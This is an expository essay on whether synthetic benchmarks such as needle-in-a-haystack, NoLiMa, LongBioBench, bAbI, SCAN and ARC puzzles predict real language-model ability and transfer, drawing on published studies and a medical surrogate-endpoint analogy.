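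To look for potemkins, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave the models three kinds of task that used the same concepts: deciding whether something was an example, producing an example under given constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

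For concepts that the models had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for deciding, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. A model that guesses yes or no on the deciding questions will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions to make guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of them wrong.

Another experiment tested whether the models' errors were consistent or their answers contradicted each other. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether that text was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering.

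*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either, and the experiment doesn't show that models fail in an inhuman way. The post also points out that the experiment didn't test people on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar worry about difficulty by giving examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. Results from people would have been much better evidence.

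They also anticipated the objection that a single definition is too little to count as a keystone. In a simulation, they required some correct yes-or-no answers as well as the definition, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

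A different objection to their automated method is that it can count other mistakes as misunderstanding. The method starts from questions that a model has answered correctly, has the model write and answer related questions, and then has it grade its own answers. Half of the answers are deliberately wrong, to catch a model that approves everything. A model may disagree with itself because it made a grading mistake or failed to write the wrong answer it was told to write, so the researchers claim too much when they treat the resulting error rate, about 31% before doubling, as a lower bound on misunderstanding. And o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples, had an error rate of about a third by this method, so the two procedures can't be measuring exactly the same thing.

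Given these objections, the results show only that a correct definition from these models, released in 2024 and early 2025, was weak evidence that the model could use the concept. They don't show that a high score on a long and varied exam would be equally weak evidence.

*PotARCin* (2026) answers part of the criticism. It uses grid puzzles and counts a model as knowing a puzzle's rule only if the model has written a program that solves all the puzzle's examples, which it can't do by repeating a memorized phrase. The five models tested still often contradicted their own correct programs, for instance when judging whether a new pair of grids followed the rule. A person who had written a correct program might also make mistakes when applying it to a large grid by eye, so a human comparison would be useful here too.

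### Right answers from the wrong cue

Suppose the company turns its date test into multiple choice. For each question, the program prints the right date, the day before it and the day after it, in random order. A model that always picks the date that falls between the other two will score 100% without adding any days.

Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that correlates with right answers in the test but has nothing to do with the ability. Messick called the human version construct-irrelevant easiness. His term also covers tests whose material the test-taker already knows, such as a sight-reading test on a piece the musician has practised.

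This kind of cue is a particular danger for synthetic benchmarks, because a careless line in the generating program puts it in every question, while a human writer's habits affect only the questions that person writes. Keeping the questions secret or generating new ones does not remove the cue.

One way to check for a cue is to hide the question and show the model only the three dates. If the dates contain no cue, the model should be right about a third of the time, and on 500 questions a score above 40% would be very unlikely by chance. A high score would show that the test can be passed without the ability, but this model might still have it, since a model that can add days to dates may also be able to spot the middle one. To find out, the company has to remove the cue, for example by making both wrong dates later than the right one, and see whether accuracy on the full question falls.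 This tests only the cue the company thought of, so the model could still be relying on another.

### When a better score brings no better result

A test with no shortcuts can still mislead someone who cares about a more distant outcome. In medicine, for example, a trial that waits to see whether patients live longer takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, something quicker such as blood pressure or tumour size. AI evaluators use proxy tasks in the same way, when the target outcome is too slow or costly to measure.

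A well-known warning comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, confident that this would save lives. The CAST researchers took patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died more often than those on the placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial early.

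The extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. A proxy can correlate with an outcome because both share a cause, such as damaged heart muscle, in which case changing the proxy may not change the outcome. A treatment can also do harm in a way the proxy doesn't measure.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a trustworthy surrogate. In plain words, once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, this means

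P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A surrogate has to reflect the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If the extra heartbeats had met this criterion, and fewer of them had always meant a lower risk, the drugs that suppressed them would have reduced deaths.

For a benchmark, the "treatment" is whatever a developer did to raise the score. Suppose several models get 99% on the date test, some because they were trained on thousands of questions from a similar program and others because they are better models overall. If the specially trained models give the law office more wrong deadlines, the test fails Prentice's criterion, because knowing how a model reached its score helps predict its errors even when the score is known. Cronbach and Meehl made much the same point about coaching for school tests. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, the test remains a valid measure of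 intellectual functioning, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) connects such gaps between score and ability in AI with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Checking scores against the real outcome takes a lot of work, because someone has to measure that outcome for at least some models, and the proxy was meant to avoid that work. The check also covers only the training methods developers have used so far. Even if scores correlated strongly with good results among last year's models, a new way of raising the score could still improve the proxy without improving the outcome, as the heart drugs did.

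## Does finding a planted sentence show that a model can use a long document?

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take in at once. By 2024 many models had windows of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and some accepted a million or more. Developers wanted evidence that their models could use all that text, so they tested them on an artificial task as an inexpensive substitute for real work with long documents.

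Gregory Kamradt published the best-known test of this kind, needle-in-a-haystack, in 2023. A program joins essays by Paul Graham into a text of a chosen length and inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth. The model then has to answer a question about that sentence. Evaluators repeat this at many lengths and depths.

Leading models soon found the planted sentence nearly every time. Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software, wrote in *Context Rot* (2025) that such scores led people to believe the problem of handling long inputs was largely solved.

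The scores are less surprising given how easy a typical item is. In one of Chroma's examples, the needle is a sentence about the best writing tip the author got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The question is what the best writing advice from the college classmate was. Anyone could find that sentence with a word processor's search box, without reading the essays. The needle is also unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to retrieve, as *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out. The whole answer is in one place, so the model doesn't have to combine information from different parts of the document.

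Both of Messick's threats to validity apply here. The test leaves out most of what people do with long documents, and models can easily find the right answer by matching words. A test with these faults can still predict useful things, so researchers had to check whether this one does.

### Seven kinds of work with long texts

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared needle scores with results on tasks closer to real applications. It tested 59 models on seven categories of task, with inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 at 128,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

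| Category | What the model has to do | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original needle test, for comparison | Find one planted sentence | 100 | 100 |
| Synthetic recall | Find planted facts among similar decoys, or one entry in a long list | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Answer a question from a pile of search results | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| Long-document questions | Answer questions about a novel or a film script | 57.4 | 45.6 |
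| Summarization | Summarize a novel or a set of legal documents | 43.6 | 31.5 |
| Re-ranking | List the ten most relevant passages in order | 47.9 | 15.0 |
| Generation with citations | Write an answer and cite passages for each sentence | 45.3 | 3.4 |
| Many-shot learning | Learn to sort questions and requests from many labelled examples | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| Average of the seven categories | | 63.8 | 47.0 |

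These models are from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the pattern across the rows matters more than the levels. Both models had perfect needle scores at every length, yet Llama-3.1-8B could hardly write a properly cited answer at 128,000 tokens. This was mostly because of the length, since it scored 35.4 on the same task at 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o's citation score barely changed, from 45.8 at 8,000 tokens to 45.3 at 128,000, so its modest scores reflect a hard task and strict marking and have little to do with length.

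GPT-4o's average over all seven categories was also nearly the same at both lengths, 63.9 and 63.8. This is consistent with the needle test, but the average combines large changes in opposite directions. Re-ranking fell from 75.6 at the shorter length to 47.9 at the longer one, while long-document questions rose from 40.4 to 57.4. They rose because the researchers made the shorter inputs by cutting off the ends of the books, so at 8,000 tokens the model was answering questions about chapters that were missing from its input.

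To measure how well synthetic tests predict the other categories, Yen and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 30 models trained to follow instructions, the needle test's correlation with each application category was no higher than 0.8. The average score on RULER, a larger suite of synthetic long-context tasks, did little better, with every correlation below 0.85.

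Yen and colleagues call the needle test a "poor predictor", although a correlation close to 0.8 would be considered high in psychology. Most models scored either perfectly or near zero on the test, so the correlation must come largely from separating models that break down at 128,000 tokens from models that don't. Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, for example, scored 100 up to 32,000 tokens and 18 at 128,000. The test is useful for detecting such failures, and they still recommend simple synthetic tests as a sanity check during development.

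The needle score can't predict which of the models that pass will do better on HELMET. Five of the six leading models that the researchers compared in detail scored 100 on the needle test, but their HELMET averages ranged from 47.0 to 63.8. A poor needle score was not a reliable sign of a low HELMET average either. The sixth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only 45.3 on the needle test at that length, but its HELMET average of 62.7 was second only to GPT-4o's.

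Performance in one application category was often a poor guide to performance in another, too. Scores for summarization, many-shot learning, and writing correct answers with proper citations correlated weakly with scores in the other categories. Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral, is an extreme case. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 12.1 on synthetic recall and 0 on re-ranking, but its 84.4 on many-shot learning nearly matched GPT-4o's score. Such uneven results would be very hard to explain if using a long document were a single ability.

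Some of the low scores have more to do with following instructions than with reading. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered questions without the required citation markers, left out the rankings, or refused because of copyright concerns. Yen and colleagues think it should lose marks for this, since users need models to do as they ask. That is fair, but it makes the model's 9.1 on re-ranking a misleading measure of comprehension. Length still seems to matter, because the same model scored 76.3 on re-ranking at 8,000 tokens.

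HELMET's tasks are tests too, so its correlations are between one set of test scores and another. Nobody measured whether a lawyer could rely on the summaries.

### Taking away the matching words

If models pass the needle test by matching words, removing the words shared by the question and the needle should make the test harder. Modarressi and colleagues built a benchmark called NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", to do this. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle places a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The needle doesn't mention Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there and make the connection while reading.

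*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa results for two small open models from Alibaba. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task over the same range, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell less, from 86.4% to 77.0%. These results don't show what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

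Length explains the decline but not the low starting point. Chroma found that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge and reading together, and a small model may lack some of the facts it needs, such as where an opera house is. Missing knowledge can't fully explain the low starting point, though. The method in the same 2026 paper adjusts how a model encodes word positions according to the question, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens. A change to where the model looks is unlikely to have taught it geography, so the model had probably been failing to find some needles that it could have understood.

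*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. These citations help separate answers based on the text from lucky guesses.

Chroma's own experiment better isolates the effect of length. Its researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. They hid these in essays or research papers, at eight input lengths and eleven positions, and tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. With short inputs, the better models did well even on the loosely related needles. As the researchers added irrelevant text, accuracy fell, and it fell faster for those needles. The question and the needle hadn't changed, so the extra text must have caused the drop.

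Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One gave the best writing tip from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to say they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Chroma has a commercial interest in these findings because it makes retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model has less to read. The case for buying such software is stronger if long inputs make models unreliable. However, the company published its code so that others could repeat the work, and the academic results on distractors are consistent with its findings. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the effects may be quite different today.

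### A synthetic test that predicts better

The problem with the needle test might come from its particular design rather than from its being synthetic. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a good case for this in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* with LongBioBench, a benchmark made up entirely of invented biographies. A program gives each person a birthdate, birthplace, hobby, university, major and city of work, and puts each fact into a template sentence. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 biographies. The easiest questions are about one fact, such as a person's hobby. Harder ones involve reworded facts, several people at once, or comparisons of age.

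LongBioBench and RULER are both generated by programs, while HELMET uses application tasks. Yet LongBioBench scores correlated more closely with HELMET scores (0.853 across the 12 models tested on both) than with RULER scores (0.559).

A better explanation is competition from similar sentences, since every other biography also has a sentence about a hobby in the same form. Removing shared words can't be the reason, at least for the easiest questions, because the person's full name appears in both the question and the sentence with the answer, so the search box would still find it. The wrong passages in HELMET's search-result tasks also resemble the question, because they come from a real search for it, and those tasks predicted the other categories better than the synthetic ones did. Within RULER, the tasks that surrounded the needle with other needles were also better predictors than the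 plain ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this by moving the same facts from the biographies into Paul Graham's essays. A version of Qwen2.5-7B built for inputs of a million tokens did better with the essays. The gap was 7.9% when the model had to find one fact and 88.9% in harder conditions with more facts to find. The researchers conclude that a needle that doesn't belong in its surroundings gives models a shortcut. But moving the facts also removed all the competing hobbies and birthplaces, so we can't tell whether the essays were easier because the facts didn't belong there or because there were no competing facts. In another of their experiments, accuracy fell as they made competing facts more common, which suggests that such facts matter a lot.

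LongBioBench also separates finding facts from using them. GPT-4o and two Qwen models scored above 85% on the questions that mainly required finding facts. No model scored above 66.5% on the reasoning questions, though most of these needed only simple arithmetic with ages. When the text was only 2,000 tokens long, almost all the models were nearly perfect on every kind of task but one, so they could do the arithmetic in short texts.

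Twelve models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 0.853 runs from about 0.55 to 0.96. If the 0.559 also comes from 12 models, its interval runs from about 0 to 0.86. In a sample this small, one unusual model can change the correlation a great deal. Yen and colleagues publish both RULER and HELMET averages for six models, and the rank correlation between them is 0.14, but it rises to 0.5 when Gemini 1.5 Pro is left out.

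The 18 models that Yang and colleagues tested also varied widely in strength, from a Llama with a billion parameters to GPT-4o, and nearly any sensible test would put those two in the right order. Someone choosing a product is usually comparing models of similar strength, and a high correlation across the whole range may not hold among them. The correlation of 0.853 is good evidence that synthetic tests can be useful, but it doesn't establish that a difference of a few points on LongBioBench matters for a particular job.

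### Training on planted facts

Researchers can also study the link between synthetic retrieval and real reading by training a model on synthetic retrieval and testing it on real reading. Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, using lists of number pairs for the training. Given one number, the model had to report the number paired with it and which list the pair was in. They trained Mistral 7B on just 350 of these exercises. GPT-3.5 Turbo already got about 99% of them right, so they trained it on 150 harder ones.

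Both models then got better at answering ordinary questions from 20 passages, only one of which held the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5% when the answer was in the tenth passage, a middle position where models of the time often missed information. Training on number pairs worked better than training on the question-answering task, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The improvement transferred from a task with no natural language in it, which counts against dismissing synthetic retrieval as a trick.

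*Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2024) reports a less favourable result with longer inputs. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and the same Mistral model to handle 32,000 tokens, using either a task's real training data or one of several synthetic versions. Some of these used realistic prose, and others only symbols. The table shows F1 scores, which combine completeness and precision and have a maximum of 1.

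| Task and model | Before training | Symbols only | Best synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one passage, Llama | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Answer in one passage, Mistral | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Three linked facts, Llama | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Three linked facts, Mistral | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Citing two supporting documents, Llama | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
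| Citing two supporting documents, Mistral | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Synthetic data nearly always helped, but real data did better in five of the six rows, sometimes by a wide margin. No single recipe for synthetic data was always best, and realistic data did not always help. On the single-passage task, training on the most realistic synthetic set lowered Llama's score to 0.31. Zhao and colleagues point out that Xiong and colleagues used inputs of about 4,000 tokens and fewer training examples, which may explain why the two studies disagree about whether synthetic data can beat real data.

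To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier text as it writes each new token. Some of these, known as retrieval heads, specialize in copying relevant text. For each head the researchers calculated a score

S = |G ∩ y| / |y|

where y is the set of tokens in the right answer and G is the set of tokens that the head retrieved. A head retrieves a token if, while the model is writing it, the head puts most of its attention on that same token in the document. A head that did this for three of an answer's four tokens would score 0.75.

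On the task with three linked facts, Llama had 129 attention heads with retrieval scores above zero after training on real data, 112 after training on realistic synthetic data and 74 after training on symbols only. Roughly four in five of the heads found after synthetic training also appeared after training on real data. The more closely a model's heads matched those from real data, the better it tended to do on the real task. Switching off retrieval heads hurt performance much more than switching off other heads.

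But having the right heads was not enough. On the single-passage task, the researchers copied the activity of the shared heads from the Llama trained on real data into the Llama trained on symbols. The second model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.73, but only to 0.50 when they copied randomly chosen heads instead. Training on symbols had apparently trained the right components but hadn't taught the model to use them well on ordinary prose. This explains only part of the gap, because the gains were small on the other two tasks and copying didn't help at all for the best synthetic sets.

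Training on long texts can also improve retrieval without improving much else. Yang and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-7B as its developers extended its context window from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy at finding facts rose quickly and peaked early, but its accuracy on most of the reasoning tasks stayed at around 10%. It got worse at citing sources and at reporting that an answer was missing.

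The heads also differed between tasks. Llama's heads for the two question-answering tasks had a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. The heads that picked out document numbers for citations had similarities of only 0.44 and 0.59 with those two sets. This fits HELMET's finding that models good at answering from a long text were often poor at citing it.

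## Does mastering artificial puzzles make a model better at other things?

Training on planted facts made some models better at reading real documents, so practice on an artificial task can improve performance on a different one. Researchers were counting on this well before today's language models. They built small artificial tasks as stepping stones towards language understanding, and systems soon got near-perfect scores on several of them.

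### Twenty toy tasks

In 2015 researchers at Facebook introduced bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*). Each task tests one skill, such as counting, negation or finding a route between rooms. The stories come from a program that simulates a small world and reports the events in short English sentences. A typical world has four people, six places and three objects, and the whole vocabulary is 150 words. In one story John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is.

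The researchers trained each system on 1,000 questions per task and tested it on another 1,000. They counted 95% as a pass, a threshold they call arbitrary. An LSTM, a standard neural network of the time, passed none of the tasks. The group's own memory network, which stores each sentence and looks up the relevant ones, passed seven. An extended version passed 16 and averaged 93%, so the paper that introduced the benchmark also reported a system that passed most of its tasks. That system failed the other four, which were counting, listing objects, judging positions and finding routes.

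The network's training data marked which sentences it needed for each answer, which is help a real reader doesn't get. The training and test stories also came from the same simulator and shared the same regularities. In the task about people's motives, for example, hungry characters go to the kitchen, so a system can score well by linking "hungry" to "kitchen". A crude classifier based on short runs of words scored 76% on that task, compared with an average of 34% across all twenty.

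Weston and colleagues thought that a system could solve all twenty tasks without being close to full reasoning, and they wanted any successful method tested on real data too. They considered failure more informative, because a system that fails one of these tasks will probably also fail at real tasks that need the same kind of reasoning.

### A language with twenty rules

SCAN, introduced in 2018, tests whether a system can combine familiar words in new ways. For example, a system that has seen "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" has to turn the new command "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), all the commands come from 20 grammar rules and about 20 words. General-purpose neural networks often failed, so researchers designed specialised systems, several of which reached 100%.

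Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) tested in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* whether such systems could also handle questions written by people. They used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and Spider, a set of questions that a system must translate into the database language SQL. The table shows the percentage of questions that three systems answered correctly. NQG is the researchers' own grammar-based parser, CGPS is a neural network specialised for SCAN, and T5-Base is a general language model from Google.

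| Test | NQG | CGPS | T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 100 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 100 | 99.7 | 62.0 |
| SCAN, longer examples than in training | 100 | 20.3 | 14.4 |
| GeoQuery, standard test | 76.8 | 62.1 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer examples than in training | 37.4 | 9.3 | 39.1 |
| Spider, random test questions | 1.3 | not tested | 82.0 |

NQG looks for the smallest grammar that reproduces its training examples. On SCAN it finds rules such as "repeat three times whatever comes before 'thrice'". A handful of such rules covers the whole language, because the program that generated it used only a handful. In SQL, one phrase of a question can affect several separate parts of the query, and NQG rarely found a rule that fitted. It answered only 1.5% of the random Spider questions, though 87.5% of those answers were right.

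T5's results also test what Weston and colleagues said about failure. T5 did slightly worse than CGPS on SCAN's longer examples, but its accuracy was about four times as high on GeoQuery's, so a poor SCAN score was a bad guide to which system would do better on real questions. SCAN did expose a real weakness in T5, though, because its accuracy on GeoQuery also fell, from 92.9% to 39.1%, when the examples got longer.

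Some methods that worked on SCAN also helped on other tasks. Shaw and colleagues built a system that uses NQG's answer when NQG produces one and T5's otherwise. On GeoQuery's longer examples, it scored 52.2%, compared with 39.1% for T5-Base alone. They also cite an earlier specialised system that scored 100% on SCAN and 86.1% on GeoQuery, although it needed some manual engineering for each task.

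By 2022 a large language model could solve SCAN from 14 worked examples in its prompt. A twenty-rule grammar and a general language model can both master the benchmark, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which kind of system produced it.

### A gap that pretraining mostly closed

Researchers used the 2020 benchmark Long Range Arena to compare network designs on long inputs. Its six tasks have inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. They include evaluating nested lists of operations, judging film reviews read one character at a time, and tracing lines in a picture supplied as a string of pixels. The original transformer, the design behind most language models, averaged 53.66%. A newer design called S4, which carries a running summary along the sequence, averaged 86.09%. Many researchers took such results as a reason to look for alternatives to the transformer.

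These models had all started from random values and learned only from the labelled examples, while developers of real language models pretrain them first. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) added this step. They first had each model predict missing pieces of the benchmark's own training inputs, using no other data, and then trained it on the task as usual. A transformer of the original size rose from 53.66% to 81.34%. A larger and more modern transformer rose from 74.28% to 86.21%, while S4 rose only from 86.09% to 86.75%. The gap between the larger transformer and S4 therefore shrank from nearly 12 points to about half a point. Extra computing doesn't explain the gains, since pretraining also helped when both approaches used the same amount.

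S4 had done well partly because its designers chose starting values that make the influence of early inputs fade slowly, which suits tasks where the relevant inputs are far apart. A transformer has to learn this from data, and it didn't learn it well from the labelled examples alone. S4 still had an advantage on very long inputs. On a version of the line-tracing task with 65,536 pixels, it reached 87.11% after pretraining, while the transformer needed too much compute to run.

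### Small networks that solve grid puzzles

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised much larger hopes for a small network, HRM, which it presented as an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems". HRM is loosely modelled on the brain, with one module for slow planning and another for fast detail, and has 27 million parameters, compared with a language model's billions. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved very hard Sudokus and found the best routes through large mazes almost perfectly. It also scored 40.3% on the first ARC-AGI, ahead of the 34.5% of OpenAI's o3-mini.

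*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports tests of the HRM model by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles. HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of puzzles, which ARC Prize considers impressive for such a small model, but scored only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the brain-inspired design, it scored within about five points of HRM. Letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled its score.

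Each ARC puzzle comes with a few worked examples, and HRM trains on the examples from the puzzles it will be tested on, though never on the test answers. In another ablation, ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data. HRM's score on the public puzzles fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the score didn't depend on those extra puzzles. But training on the 400 test puzzles together may still have helped HRM solve each one. ARC Prize expects a model trained on one puzzle at a time to score about 21%, as a similar system did, but it didn't run that experiment.

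HRM also identifies each puzzle by a number and can't attempt one whose number it hasn't seen in training, so solving a new puzzle requires training the network again. This is a legitimate way to solve ARC puzzles, but it is weak evidence that the trained network is a general-purpose reasoner.

HRM's successor works in much the same way. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters, which scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that this model's accuracy dropped to zero when it received a blank or random puzzle number. Voting among 1,000 attempts accounted for 10.75 points of its score. These analyses deal with ARC puzzles, so they don't explain the near-perfect Sudoku and maze scores.

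### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

Small networks like HRM can't read a question in English, so they have no other tasks to transfer their skill to. Language models can, so researchers can train one on a narrow task and see what else changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions that a stronger model had written. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

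| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

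Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised every other score in the table. Supervised fine-tuning helped with science and planning, but made the model worse at coding and much worse at simple tasks such as following instructions. The mathematics scores alone would make the two models look nearly equal.

Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words far less than fine-tuning did. When they asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's answer had a different rank in the original model's predictions. The fine-tuned model's answer had 158 such tokens, including many repetitions of "Wait", a word more suited to long calculations.

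They also compared more than 20 published models and saw the same pattern. Those models differ in many other ways, though, and the measure the researchers used can mislead. Their transferability index is

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics)

where ΔR is the average gain on a group of tests, each as a fraction of the starting score. By this index, another fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B transferred to other reasoning tasks about nine times as well as the reinforcement-learning model, with 741.5 against 79.6. Its mathematics had risen only to 32.3, which made the denominator small, and its planning score had gone from 10.7 to 69.3, which counts as a gain of 548%. The raw scores are a safer guide.

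Work from 2026 has weakened the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the limited transfer of supervised fine-tuning after short training but got a different result after longer training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison gives the two methods unequal amounts of data. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while fine-tuning used one correct solution.

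With those unequal amounts, reinforcement learning raised the model's average on general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning did worse. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 ended in a wrong answer. This time fine-tuning did about as well. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. This method can't replace reinforcement learning, because most of its data comes from a model trained that way. But the results suggest that the training data matters at least as much as the training method.

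Some of these gains and losses may have little to do with reasoning. In Hou and colleagues' results, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model was probably giving its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. The untrained model's 10.7 on Huan and colleagues' planning test may have a similar cause. If so, part of the jump to 65 or more came from learning how to present an answer.

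Researchers also disagree about how much transfer occurs. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms performance in other areas less than fine-tuning does, but it found only limited gains outside mathematics. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) still described the extent of transfer as actively debated.

### Practice on logic puzzles

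The best evidence that puzzles can help comes from *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind HRM. Their program generates facts and rules with made-up words, along with four conclusions, only one of which follows. They can adjust the depth of the proof (the number of steps it takes) and the richness of the logic. The simplest version uses only "if-then" rules, and richer versions add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

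The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these puzzles with reinforcement learning and tested it on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. Its average score rose from 49.39% to 60.05% with the richest logic, but levelled off at around 52% with the two simplest versions. Supervised fine-tuning on the puzzles didn't reproduce the gains, and neither did reinforcement learning with rewards that ignored whether the answer was right. The improvement therefore seems to depend on learning to get the puzzles right rather than on extra training in general.

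Other puzzle studies report smaller or more mixed effects. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person always lies or always tells the truth, raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks by 2.78%. Training on Sudoku and Kakuro, another number puzzle, sometimes made models worse at logic problems. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on Knights and Knaves helped with mathematics but hurt coding.

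Two studies suggest that some of what a model learns from artificial problems carries over to other tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) fine-tuned a model on solved puzzles alone and found that its answers to hard mathematics problems took on the pattern of checking and recovering from mistakes found in the puzzle solutions. This pattern doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning on questions about fictional facts, and the model got better at real questions that require linking several facts. The fictional facts were no use for the real questions, so the model must have learned something about combining facts.

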